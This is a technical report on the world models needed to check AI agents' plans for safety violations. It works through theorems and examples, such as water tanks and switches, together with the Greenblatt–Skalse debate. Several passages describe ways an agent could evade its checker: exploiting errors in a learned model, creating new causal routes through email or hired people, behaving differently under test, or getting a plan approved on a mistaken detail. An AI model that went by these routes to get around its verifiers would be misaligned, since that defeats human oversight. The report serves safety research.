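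To judge whether a model is adequate, someone has to know both how it works and what it is for, which may be difficult when different people know these things. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (2021), Bokulich and Parker argue that data are also representations, and that people should evaluate them by their adequacy for particular purposes. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (2026), Wallis objects that adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes.

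Wallis's objection is about data, but a similar problem could arise with world models. Suppose a company builds a general model of town water systems and sells it to plants, which use it to check agents that the company has never seen. The company knows which errors in its model cancel each other out, but it doesn't know what the agents can do or how many plans they compare, so it cannot tell whether the model is adequate for checking them. The plants may know their agents well but not know about the errors.

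The problem is smaller when a team builds a model for one fixed predicate, because the builders then know exactly what the model has to predict, even though nobody can list the plans. They can also publish the limits within which they trust it, such as covering any valve schedule but not the failure of a valve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly recommends that designers represent the domain in which each piece of the world model applies. The plant would still have to establish that its agent cannot take the system outside those limits, which could be harder than modelling the tank if the agent has an email account.

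## Theorems on when only one model remains adequate

In the tank example, two errors cancelled until the agent shut the outlet. Each further action or predicate can expose another error, so after enough of them the true model might be the only adequate one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards how to act, have proved theorems about when this happens. The answer is quite different for predictions one step ahead and predictions many steps ahead.

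### Two models that do the same job

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from what a planner does with a model. The planner has a function v that gives each state a number, for instance how good it is to be there, and it uses the model to work out the average of that number after one step. For a policy π in state s, the one-step prediction is the expected value

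E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ].

The policy picks the action a, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state s′. The immediate reward is r(s, a), and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same one-step prediction in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

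A safety predicate fits this scheme. Let v be 1 in every state where the tank has overflowed and 0 otherwise. The expected value of v at the next step is then the probability of an overflow. If two models have the same rewards and give the same overflow probability for every action, they are value equivalent for this predicate, even if they make different predictions about the taste of the water.

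Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains (or none, if the designers chose a class of models that doesn't include it). For each state, there is a function that equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and its expected value is the probability of moving to that state. The policies include some that take each action. So a model that passes every test has every probability right, and is therefore the globally correct model that the original argument requires.

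With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, policies that assign one action to each state. The test needs only the five that take the same action in every state, because any other policy is a state-by-state mixture of those five. The functions can't be reduced in this way, so the designers need as many independent functions as there are states to pin down the model.

### From 450 free numbers to 400

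With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 state-action pairs. Each pair has nine free numbers, because the probabilities of the ten possible next states add up to one. A model therefore has 450 free numbers if the rewards are known.

Now suppose the model must correctly predict one predicate, one step ahead, for every action. The predicate must be true in some states and false in others, because otherwise its probability is always one or zero and every model predicts it correctly. Correct predictions fix one number per pair, the total probability of the violating states, and leave up to 400 numbers free. Fewer are free where the true probability of a violation is zero. If three of the ten states are violations and an action can't lead to any of them, the model must give each of the three probability zero, which leaves six free numbers for that pair instead of eight.

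| What the model must get right, one step ahead | Numbers fixed | Numbers still free, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 450 |
| One predicate, under one policy | 10 | 440 |
| One predicate, for every action | 50 | 400 |
| Four independent predicates, for every action | 200 | 250 |
| Nine independent predicates, for every action | 450 | 0 |

Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound. The number of free numbers in a value-equivalent model is at most

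|S| (|S||A| − mk).

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, m is the number of policies that are not state-by-state mixtures of the others, and k is the number of functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. For one predicate and all five actions, the bound is 10 × (50 − 5) = 450, which is no reduction. The bound is loose because it leaves out the rule that probabilities sum to one. That rule is equivalent to predicting a constant function correctly, so we can count the constant function as a second function. With k = 2, the bound becomes 10 × (50 − 10) = 400, which matches the direct count.

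The reply looks very strong so far. In the harbour example, even a specification of 100 predicates would fix only about 100 of the roughly one million numbers for a typical state and action.

### Many steps ahead

A checker usually has to look more than one step ahead. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total of discounted future rewards from each state. If the reward is −1 for every hour the tank overflows and 0 otherwise, the value is minus the expected number of overflow hours, with later hours counting for less. An overflow within n hours lowers the discounted total by at least γ^n, so its probability is at most the size of the value divided by γ^n. If γ is 0.99 and the value is −0.01, the chance of an overflow in the next 100 hours is at most 2.7%.

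Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives the true value function of each. This is a weaker requirement than correct one-step predictions for every function, and in general many models meet it even when the set contains all policies. In a three-state version of one of their constructions, the water goes from low to high to overflowing in successive hours, then back to low, whatever the agent does. With γ at 0.9, the values are about −2.99, −3.32 and −3.69. A false model in which the level never changes can give the same values if each state has an hourly penalty of a tenth of the size of its value (0.299, 0.332 and 0.369), even though the model always wrongly predicts the next hour's water level.

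That trick works by changing the rewards. The designers of a checker write the predicate themselves, so they know the penalty is 1 in an overflow and 0 elsewhere and can reject the false model immediately.

Proposition 2 of the 2021 paper implies that a model is properly value equivalent exactly when, for each policy, it makes the correct one-step prediction of that policy's true value function. This is because the model's value function for a policy is the only function that its one-step calculation for that policy leaves unchanged. If the calculation leaves the true value function unchanged, the two value functions must be the same.

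Proposition 3 applies when each state has two parts, x and y, and the value functions of all the policies in the set depend only on x. Some models that are wrong about y are then still properly value equivalent. The proof constructs one by keeping the true probabilities for x and resetting y to the same value at every step. If x is the water level and y is the taste, such a model could predict that the water tastes of chlorine every hour, whatever anyone does, and still predict overflows correctly.

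### How one predicate can fix the whole model

Proposition 3 applies only if the values are independent of y under every policy in the set, which is a serious restriction for an open-ended agent. Neither paper gives a condition under which one predicate and many policies rule out every model except the true one. With known rewards, a sufficient condition follows from Proposition 2 in a few lines. The derivation is original to this report.

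Take a state s, an action a and any policy π that takes a in s. Write p for the true probabilities, p̃ for the model's, and v_π for the true value function of π. By Proposition 2, the one-step predictions of v_π must agree. The known reward is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) v_π(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_π(s′),

where both sums run over all next states s′. Each policy that takes a in s contributes one such equation, and the rule that probabilities sum to one contributes another, for the constant function. Suppose these value functions and the constant function together *span* all functions of the state, meaning that every function is a weighted sum of them. Then the only solution is p̃ = p, so the prediction for that state and action is fixed. If the condition holds for every pair, only the true model remains, even though the specification has a single predicate.

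A tank with three levels shows how quickly this can happen. "Fill" raises the level from low to high and from high to overflowing, where it stays. "Drain" lowers it one level at a time, and γ is 0.9. What must a model predict when the tank is filled from low?

A correct one-step prediction of overflow only rules out an overflow in the next hour. The model could still say that the level stays low. Now consider two policies that fill when the level is low:

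- The careful policy drains at the other two levels. Its values are 0 at low, 0 at high and −1 at overflowing.
- The reckless policy always fills. Its values are −8.1, −9 and −10.

In reality, filling from low always leads to high. Under the careful policy, the expected value of the next state must therefore be 0, so the model can assign no probability to overflowing. Under the reckless policy, the expected value must be −9, and any probability on low would raise it. Two policies and one predicate are therefore enough to force the model to predict, correctly, that the level goes to high with certainty.

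Taste can become relevant in the same way. Suppose the water either tastes of chlorine or doesn't, and this never changes. If no policy reacts to the taste, Proposition 3 applies and the model may be wrong about it. But the agent could follow a policy that is careful when the water tastes of chlorine and reckless when it doesn't. At the low level, the value of this policy is 0 with the taste and −8.1 without it. A model that gets the taste wrong now gets the overflow wrong too, because the taste changes how the agent acts, even though nothing in the plumbing depends on chlorine.

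I think this is the best mathematical support for the argument for a globally correct model. It also makes the LessWrong critic's worry about intermediate variables precise. A variable matters if the risk of a violation depends on it under some policy the agent could follow, and an agent that can react to anything it observes can make a great many variables matter.

Several conditions loosen this requirement, though. The designers may leave out policies that depend on details the agent can't sense, unless those details affect the tank in some other way. A checker that approves only fixed schedules of actions has fewer value functions to get right, because a schedule doesn't react to anything. Physical limits loosen the requirement even more. If a spillway prevents overflows whatever the agent does, every policy has value 0 in every state that isn't already an overflow. For those states, the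 model then only has to predict correctly that no action leads to an overflow.

The theorem also requires exact equality, but operators can usually tolerate some error. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that filling from low fails half the time, leaving the level unchanged. It puts the value of the reckless policy at −7.36 instead of −8.1, an error of 9%. An operator could accept that error when telling reckless policies from careful ones, but near a strict limit on risk it could lead them to approve a bad policy.

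### What generality costs in data

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied how much experience a learner needs to build its model if it receives the reward function only afterwards. Their algorithm first learns a policy for reaching each state as reliably as possible. It then follows policies picked at random from these, records what happens and estimates the transition probabilities. Once a planner has a reward function, it can use these estimates to find a nearly optimal policy without more data.

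*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a learner that must do well on a list of N tasks, a case between a single task and unrestricted rewards. For unrestricted rewards, Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, have since proved a higher minimum on the exploration needed when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. An earlier algorithm achieves this minimum, up to logarithmic factors.

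| What the learner must handle | Episodes needed, without constants | Where the bound appears |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward function | about SAH²/ε² | Jin and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| N tasks | at least log(N) SAH²/ε² | *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* |
| Any reward function | at least S²AH²/ε² | Jin and colleagues |
| Any reward function, probabilities may vary by step | at least S²AH³/ε² | Ridel and Cohen |

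Going from one known reward to any reward multiplies the data needed by about S, the number of states: ten for ten states, and about a million for the harbour. Covering a long list of tasks takes far less data, because the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which only doubles between a thousand tasks and a million. The task-agnostic paper attributes even this logarithm mostly to the work of estimating N reward functions, which designers avoid if they have written the predicates themselves.

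The saving may not appear at coarse accuracy. For a limited class of rewards, Ridel and Cohen prove that their algorithm needs at most about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes. The second term grows with S² and is the larger of the two unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 1/240 for 10 states and 24 hourly steps.

A checker with one predicate may need more data than the lowest bound suggests, because that bound is for finding one good policy, and a checker has to judge any policy the agent proposes. An estimate that must be accurate for N cases at once typically needs more data by a factor of about log N. There are A^S policies that assign one action to each state, and the logarithm of that number is S log A, which grows in proportion to S. So even with one predicate, a checker for all policies may need much of the extra data that generality requires. This calculation is rough, but it fits the spanning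 condition, under which one predicate with many policies can take the place of many functions.

Even a learner that prepares for every reward does not learn a model that is correct everywhere. Jin and colleagues let it ignore states that every policy has only a small chance of reaching, because such states hardly change the expected reward. In one of their examples, the best policy for reaching a certain state succeeds one time in a million, so the learner may skip that state. Skipping such states is acceptable for safety if the specification tolerates risks of that size. A more awkward problem for the water plant is that the algorithm learns about overflows by steering towards them.

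### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask in *General agents contain world models* what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Their goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", and combinations in which either of two sequences will do. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent on every goal up to depth n.

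The agent's choices then reveal the transition probabilities of its environment. Suppose we want to know how often the outlet valve sticks when the agent shuts it. We give the agent a choice between two goals. It can press a red button and then shut the valve 100 times with at most k stickings, or press a blue button and do the same with more than k. A competent agent goes for the likelier goal, and its first press shows which one that is. If the valve really sticks 20% of the time, the agent will switch from blue to red when k is around 20. Richens and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind recovers each transition probability P with an error of at most

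√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the error is at most about 0.11, and it shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals. A simplified version was also tested on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell at roughly the rate the theorem suggests, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although for randomising agents the failure rate must be below one half and the recovered model is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals. The number needed grows exponentially with depth, whereas the total number of goals at a given depth grows doubly exponentially.

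These theorems show what an open-ended agent must know, not that checking the agent takes a full world model. A checker can need far less, just as a patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without working out how its parts move. The proof also uses goals that test each transition separately. If we replace "the valve sticks" with "the tank overflows at the next step", the same procedure recovers only one probability for each state and action, or 50 of the 450 numbers. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for one-step goals without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For one fixed predicate over many steps, the result still depends on whether the value functions span.

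They think their result could be useful in safety work. If a capable agent contains an accurate model, developers could extract it and use it to check the agent's plans. That would answer the complaint that nobody can build good enough models. But the extraction relies on the agent making the same choices in the test as it would in real use. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible violations.

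The error bound is also weakest for rare events, relative to their true probability. If an action causes an overflow one time in 1,000, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 50 allows an error of about 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. An extracted model could assign the overflow a probability of zero and still satisfy the theorem.

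## The smallest model that predicts one safety outcome for every action sequence

A model extracted from a capable agent would contain much that has nothing to do with overflows. How much of it could the operators delete and still predict every overflow correctly? Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued about a question of this kind in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, which Greenblatt criticized and Skalse defended.

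### Greenblatt and Skalse on intermediate variables

Greenblatt began by assuming that the world model has to be as smart as the AI system it checks. He thought building one by hand was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse replied that people don't necessarily have to build the model by hand, and that the model doesn't have to predict as well as the AI system, since only the variables in the specification matter. Greenblatt answered with his objection about intermediate variables.

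Skalse thought the strength of this objection depends on the specification and on how people want to use the AI system. Besides the cryptographic protocol and the bridge, he mentioned proofs that a program will finish within bounded time and memory. Suppose a program reads a file one character at a time and stops after 1,000 characters. It will stop whatever the file contains, so a proof that it stops covers every possible file without a model of what people put in files.

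Another of his examples, that an AI system "will never copy itself to an external computer", is less clear-cut. The proof is mostly about hardware if the agent's machine has no connection to any other, but if the agent can send email, whether a copy reaches another computer may depend on whether somebody opens an attachment.

Greenblatt thought that conventional tools already covered such cases. He asked Skalse to imagine a world model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but magically easy to interpret. Greenblatt didn't think it would be useful, so a useful world model would have to be smarter than GPT-3 or have a very different mix of abilities. Skalse agreed that it would do little for safety proofs. He said GPT-3's abilities were wide but shallow, while a checker mostly needs abilities that are "narrow but deep". He also asked why engineers, who already leave out a huge amount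 of complexity in small cases, couldn't do the same in medium or large ones.

Whether they can depends on which facts a model may leave out. For worlds without chance, a theorem from 1957 gives an exact answer.

### Which states a model can merge

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem at the University of Chicago. It concerns simple machines that read a string of letters and either accept or reject it. To apply it to safety, we can treat each letter as an action and acceptance as a violation. Suppose that every action has one definite result, and that a violation stays on the record, as "the tank has overflowed" does. The rule is then:

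A model can merge two states if and only if every sequence of actions leads to a violation from both or from neither.

The model can use the same state for two tanks that differ only in the taste of their water. But it must use different states for a tank with a working outlet valve and one whose valve will stick the next time it shuts, because some filling schedule would make only the tank with the bad valve overflow.

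To prove this, suppose some sequence of actions causes a violation from state s but not from state t. A model that merges s and t predicts the same safety outcome from both, so it is wrong about one of them. Now suppose instead that every sequence has the same safety outcome from s as from t, and the agent takes the same action a in each. If some sequence had different outcomes from the two resulting states, then a followed by that sequence would have different outcomes from s and t, which contradicts the assumption. So the model can merge the resulting states too, and each action still leads from a merged state to a single next state.

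Merging everything that the rule allows gives the smallest exact model. Any exact model needs at least one state for each merged group, or it would treat two situations as the same even though some plan has a different safety outcome in each. The world determines which group each action leads to, so two models with exactly one state per group can differ only in the names of their states. The theorem also implies that a finite exact model exists only if the number of groups is finite.

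Researchers call a model that merges many states of a more detailed model an *abstraction*. If the agent loses actions, the model can merge at least as many states as before. Adding actions may require the model to split some merged groups, just as considering more policies leaves fewer value-equivalent models.

### Ten switches

Suppose a world contains ten switches, each on or off. The agent can flip any switch and test certain ones. Testing a switch that is on causes a violation, and testing one that is off does nothing. The only safety predicate is "a violation has happened".

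If the agent can test only switch 1, three states are enough: switch 1 is off, switch 1 is on, or a violation has happened. The agent can still flip the other nine switches, but those flips don't have to change the model's state.

If the agent can test every switch, the model needs a state for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 settings and one more for a violation, or 1,025 in all. No two settings can share a state, because they differ in at least one switch, and testing that switch causes a violation from only one of them. The predicate is the same as before, but with the nine new actions, the model must track every switch.

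Greenblatt's intermediate variables appear if the agent can again test only switch 1 but has nine copying actions instead. One sets switch 1 to match switch 2, another sets switch 2 to match switch 3, and so on up the row. The agent can make the outcome depend on switch 10 by copying that switch's setting down the row to switch 1 in nine steps and then testing switch 1. Every switch can now decide whether some plan causes a violation, so the model needs 1,025 states again.

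| What the agent can do besides flipping switches | Switches that matter | States in the smallest exact model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Test switch 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Test switches 1 to 5 | 5 | 33 |
| Test any switch | 10 | 1,025 |
| Test switch 1 and copy settings down the row | 10 | 1,025 |

Ordinary testing would probably miss the role of switch 10 in the copying version. The agent has 20 actions (ten flips, nine copies and one test), which makes about ten trillion plans of ten actions. In only one of those plans does the result depend on how switch 10 was set at the start. Engineers who tried a million random plans would almost certainly conclude that switch 10 is irrelevant, whereas a planner that accounted for how copying works could find the exception straight away. Limiting the length of plans would help, because a plan of three actions can't make the result depend on any switch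 beyond switch 3.

This is also a problem for Skalse's suggestion in the discussion that developers could train a neural network to predict the variables in their definition of harm directly. The network wouldn't be interpretable, and he accepted that people might not trust it much without a theoretical guarantee about what it had learned. A network trained on random plans could fit nearly all its data while ignoring switch 10.

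The smallest model, which has 1,025 states, is still not right about everything, because it does not include the switch settings after a violation. If the switches go on working after a violation, the world has 2,048 states, since each setting can occur before or after one.

### Many states, short description

The version in which the agent can test every switch can be stored as ten settings and two rules. Flipping a switch reverses its setting, and testing a switch causes a violation if it is on. A table for the same model would have 1,025 rows and 20 columns, one for each action, or 20,500 entries. With 300 switches, the model would have about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the two rules would still describe it.

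The number of states therefore shows how many situations a model has to distinguish, but it is a poor guide to how hard the model is to write. The description is short because no switch changes what another one does. Most worlds of the same size have no such pattern. If each of the 20 actions led from each of the 1,024 settings to an arbitrary other setting, a full description would typically take about 200,000 bits.

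Chess is closer to the switches. Almost any difference between two positions can decide whether some sequence of moves ends in checkmate, so the smallest exact model can merge few positions. Positions with only the two kings left are an exception, since neither side can ever win. Yet the rules fit on a few pages, and Skalse used chess to argue that learning the rules of an environment can be much easier than learning to act well in it. He suggested training one network to play chess and another to model the rules, then proving, relative to the model of the rules, that nobody can beat the player within some number of moves. He added that the player might target errors in a learned model of the rules, which is the same problem that arises with searching agents.

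So Greenblatt could be right that every fact may matter to a predicate, and Skalse could still be right that people can build the model, but only if the facts combine in a simple way and someone knows what those facts are. An operator who can't see switch 7 can't tell whether testing it is safe, even if the rules are short.

A short description may still be hard to reason about. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could prove much about a model that takes too much computation to run on many inputs. The switches don't have this problem, because a proof about a fixed plan can take one switch at a time and check whether the plan flips it an odd or even number of times before each test. This method wouldn't work if each switch's behaviour depended on all the others.

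### Levels that vary continuously

The amount of water in a real tank varies continuously. If the agent can add any amount, a tank holding 800 cubic metres and one holding 801 need separate states, because adding 199.5 makes only the fuller one overflow. The same holds for any two levels, however close. The smallest exact model therefore has infinitely many states, but a single number specifies which state the tank is in, so counting variables is more useful than counting states.

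Control engineers do this with a theory that Rudolf Kalman developed in the early 1960s for *linear* systems, in which the next value of each variable is a weighted sum of the present values and the inputs. A *minimal realisation* is a model with the fewest variables that gives the right output for every sequence of inputs, starting from rest. A linear model is minimal exactly when it meets two conditions:

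- The inputs can bring the model to any combination of values of its variables.
- Any difference between two states would eventually show up in the output.

The smallest model is essentially unique, as in Myhill and Nerode's theorem. Two minimal realisations can differ only in their coordinates. For example, one might use the levels of two tanks and the other their sum and difference.

Suppose three empty tanks stand on a hillside. Every hour, a tenth of the water in the upper tank runs into the middle one, and a tenth of the water in the middle tank runs into the lower one. The specification concerns only the middle tank, and the agent has a pump that fills it. Until something overflows, the rule for the middle tank is

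m′ = 0.9m + 0.1u + p,

where m is the water now in the middle tank, m′ the amount an hour later, u the water in the upper tank and p the amount pumped in.

The model can leave out the lower tank, because its water never runs uphill. It can also leave out the upper tank, which stays empty, so one variable is enough. If the agent gets a second pump that fills the upper tank, the model needs two variables. The model never needs the lower tank, however many pumps of this kind the agent has.

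That last result depends on the agent being unable to change the plumbing. If it can hire someone to lay a pipe and pump water from the lower tank back to the middle one, the lower tank matters too. Kalman's theory doesn't cover this action, because the weights in the equations would then depend on what the agent does. The copying actions similarly change the connections between the switches. For an open-ended agent, the model therefore has to account for the connections the agent could create as well as those that exist today.

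### Worlds with chance

So far every action has had a definite result. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) covers systems that involve chance and whose true state nobody can see. It represents the state entirely by predictions. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the predictions for all other tests.

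Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right with equal probability, except that the system stays put if the move would take it off the end. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the action is "reset" and the system is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise.

If the 1 stands for an alarm, an operator may want to know how likely a reset is to set it off. Straight after a reset, the probability is 1. After one or two floats it is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it falls towards 0.2 as the floats continue. A record of a fixed number of recent actions can't always give the exact probability, because the last reset may have happened before the record begins. Two predictions are always enough: the probability of an alarm if someone resets now, and the probability if someone floats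 once and then resets.

Littman and colleagues prove that if a finite conventional model exists, the number of tests needed is at most the number of hidden states in the smallest one. Their proof finds the tests by trying longer and longer ones. It lists each test's probability of success from every hidden state, and keeps a test only if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists already kept. For the five positions, this search ends with five tests. It misses the two-test solution because that solution needs a more complicated formula than a weighted sum.

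A safety checker needs to observe only whether a violation has happened. Its model can then merge two histories into one state if every sequence of later actions has the same probability of causing a violation after either history. This is Myhill and Nerode's rule with probabilities in place of yes-or-no answers.

In the switch example, the number of predictions the model needs depends on which formulas it may use. If the agent can test every switch and the model may use only weighted sums, the model needs 1,025 predictions: one for each of the 1,024 sets of switches that could all be off together, since none of these is a weighted sum of the others, and one for a violation that has already happened. If the model may also multiply, and the operators' uncertainty about each switch is independent, ten probabilities are enough until there is a violation. For example, if each switch is off with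 probability one half, the probability that the agent can safely test switches 1 and 2 is one half times one half, or one quarter.

Independent rules for each switch are not enough if a contractor set all ten switches the same way and nobody knows which way. The probability of testing any one switch safely is still one half, but the probability of testing two switches safely is also one half, rather than the one quarter that multiplying their separate probabilities would give. The model therefore also has to include the contractor's habit of setting every switch the same way.

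Littman and colleagues suggested that their weighted-sum version might be much smaller than conventional models for systems made of separate parts. In *A Nonlinear Predictive State Representation*, Rudary and Singh (2003) write that weighted-sum versions had not allowed any compression, and they propose a nonlinear version that can be exponentially smaller. The calculation for the switches is consistent with Rudary and Singh's view.

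Exactness is a further problem. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) say that learning exact models of this kind cannot scale to complex systems, and they begin to develop a theory of approximate ones. For a real water plant, an exact model would also be pointless. A lorry passing outside might change the chance of an overflow by one in a billion, and an exact model would then have to include the lorry. Nearly everything has some tiny effect on nearly everything else, so an exact model of the real world would probably be enormous even for an agent that controls only two valves.

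Operators can allow for this by merging states whose risks are close enough, but then the smallest model is no longer unique, and there is no single list of facts that every adequate model must contain. Suppose an action causes a violation with probability 1.0% from state A, 1.4% from B and 1.8% from C, and the operators accept differences of up to 0.5 percentage points. They can merge A with B or B with C, but not all three, so two different models are equally small.

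### What the reply needs from the world

The reply to the argument for a globally correct model can succeed if the agent has few ways to make remote facts matter to the predicate. It can also succeed if many facts matter but combine simply enough for people to describe and establish them.

A physical barrier such as the spillway can produce the first kind, because it lets the model treat all valve settings as the same. But if the agent can get someone to block the spillway, the model has to include whether it is blocked, and the valve settings matter again when it is.

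An open-ended agent could easily make a predicate depend on remote facts without meaning any harm, because this often saves money. The price of electricity was irrelevant to the first tank, which took four hours to overflow. But suppose the agent can install a rule in the pump controller that fills the tank whenever electricity is cheap. Then the tank overflows if the price stays low for five hours. A computer that can read almost any fact and act on it works like the copying actions, and so does a person who reads the agent's emails.

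The designers can avoid some of this by choosing when the check takes place. Myhill and Nerode's rule covers fixed sequences of actions, whereas the pump rule reacts to the price. To approve the pump rule in advance, a checker needs information about how long electricity could stay cheap. If the checker instead approves each hour of pumping just before it starts, it needs only the water level and the flows, regardless of why the agent proposed the pumping. Hourly approval works only if nothing can move the valves without it and there is still time to prevent an overflow after a refusal.

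The theorem counts every route by which an agent could make what happens to the tank depend on a fact, including routes the agent is unlikely to use. There are reasons to expect most facts to stay irrelevant in practice. Using a route takes access, time and usually money, and for the great majority of facts the agent would gain nothing by it. Many routes also depend on people, who may refuse. But the better the agent is at planning, the less the operators can rely on a route being obscure.

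Designers can do more by limiting the ways the agent can affect the world, for instance by letting it output only valve settings. If it also has to write free text, it can affect the world through whoever reads its messages. Skalse wrote that useful specifications would need a model of the physics around the AI system and perhaps of human behaviour, though he thought it better to avoid modelling human behaviour if possible.

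Greenblatt has the stronger case for agents with email, a budget and a general-purpose computer. Such an agent can create new connections faster than anyone could list them, and people's reactions to its messages are far from independent of one another. Skalse has the stronger case when the output is narrow, even if the system that produces it is very capable. In his drug-design example, the AI system can output only a molecule and a dose, and the predicate is whether swallowing that dose poisons a person. Most of the facts that matter are then inside the body. There are a great many of them, but a molecule can't create new connections by contacting or hiring people.

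## Models that may raise false alarms but never miss a violation

If the agent can test all ten switches, the smallest exact model needs 1,025 states, because it must catch every plan that leads to a violation and raise no false alarms. Most operators would accept some false alarms. A model that only has to avoid missing violations can be far smaller, and it can leave out facts that matter to the predicate.

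### Why a safe result carries over to the world

A sound over-approximation allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. To make this precise, we match each real state with one or more model states. The model is sound if it meets three conditions:

1. The real starting state matches the state in which the model starts.
2. Whenever an action can take the world from one state to another, the same action can take the model from any match of the first state to some match of the second.
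3. A real state in which a safety predicate is true matches only model states that count as violations.

Suppose a plan of five actions could make the real tank overflow. The model starts in a matching state, and by the second condition it can follow each action to another matching state. After five actions it can be in a state that matches the overflow, which counts as a violation by the third condition. So every real violation has a counterpart in the model. If the checker goes through all the ways the plan can unfold in the model and finds no violation, the plan can't cause one in the world.

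The proof doesn't depend on everything in the model being possible in reality, so the model may contain any number of impossible events. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and David Long published a general result of this kind in 1994, for properties that must hold however a system behaves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes this idea in its definition of a guaranteed safe system, under which the world model should cover every potential effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate it conservatively.

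The paper suggests treating people in this way. The model gives a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against each of them. In the water plant, the set for the contractor might be "inspects the valve on time, late or never". If a missed inspection can leave the outlet stuck shut, the 800-cubic-metre tank might gain 120 cubic metres an hour. A 90-minute fill adds at most 180, so it passes whatever the contractor does, while a three-hour fill fails. The verifier can let the agent send its email about the inspection, provided that later fills are short. But the engineers still have to know that a stuck outlet is the worst thing the email could lead to.

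### What extra detail buys

A model that tracks j of the ten switches needs 2^j states for their settings and one more for a violation. When a plan tests a switch that the model doesn't track, the model allows both results, so the checker refuses the plan.

| Switches tracked | States | Switches whose tests the checker can approve | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
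| 5 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,025 | 10 | 0 |

The last column is the same in every row. Adding accurate detail to a sound model gets more plans approved but doesn't make the approved plans any safer.

The longer a plan is, the more likely the checker is to refuse it because the model lacks detail. There are 120 ways to choose three switches out of ten, and a model that tracks five switches includes all three in only ten of those choices. Even if every switch is off, the checker has to refuse about 92% of plans that test three different switches. If the model tracks eight switches, the checker still refuses 53%.

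The copying version of the example shows how a cautious model can handle Greenblatt's intermediate variables. The agent can copy settings down the row to switch 1, and random testing would almost certainly miss the plan that makes switch 10 matter. A three-state model catches that plan even though it tracks only switch 1 and does not contain switch 10. Copying switch 2 onto switch 1 could leave switch 1 on or off, so a sound model has to allow both, and the checker refuses any later test until somebody looks at switch 1.

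The engineers do need a complete list of the ways switch 1 can change. If they didn't know about the copying action, the model would break the second condition and could miss a violation. So a sound model can leave out most facts, but it must include every way those facts can affect the few it tracks. For an agent with email and a budget, listing all of those ways may be as hard as listing the agent's plans.

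### Adding detail only where an alarm is false

In *counterexample-guided refinement*, engineers use false alarms to find where the model needs more detail, so they don't have to guess in advance which switches to track. Suppose switch 3 is off, switch 7 is on, and the plan is to test switch 3, flip switch 7 and then test switch 7.

1. Start with a coarse model, here one that tracks no switches.
2. Look for a violation in the model. The model allows switch 3 to be on, so the first test might cause one.
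3. Check whether that violation is real, by following the same actions in a detailed description. Switch 3 is off, so the alarm is false.
4. Add only the detail that removes the false alarm, which means tracking switch 3, and go back to step 2.

The next alarm is about switch 7. In the detailed description, the flip turns that switch off before the test, so this alarm is also false, and the engineers add switch 7 to the model. The model now has five states and contains no violation for this plan, so the checker approves the plan. If switch 7 had been off at the start, the flip would have turned it on. The alarm would have been real, and adding more detail would not have removed it.

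Engineers have used this method on device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. The program is the detailed description, so step 3 is a calculation. A water plant has no such description, and trying the plan on the real plant could cause the overflow. Sometimes an inspection can replace step 3, because the question is about one sequence of events and somebody can go and look at switch 3.

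But every added detail is a claim that could be false. If the inspector misreads switch 3, the refined model is no longer sound. The coarse model made no claim about switch 3, so it could not be wrong about it. The agent also influences which details people add, since they refine the model in response to its plans. An agent that proposes thousands of plans may eventually get one approved because of a wrong detail.

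### Code that might contain a hidden flaw

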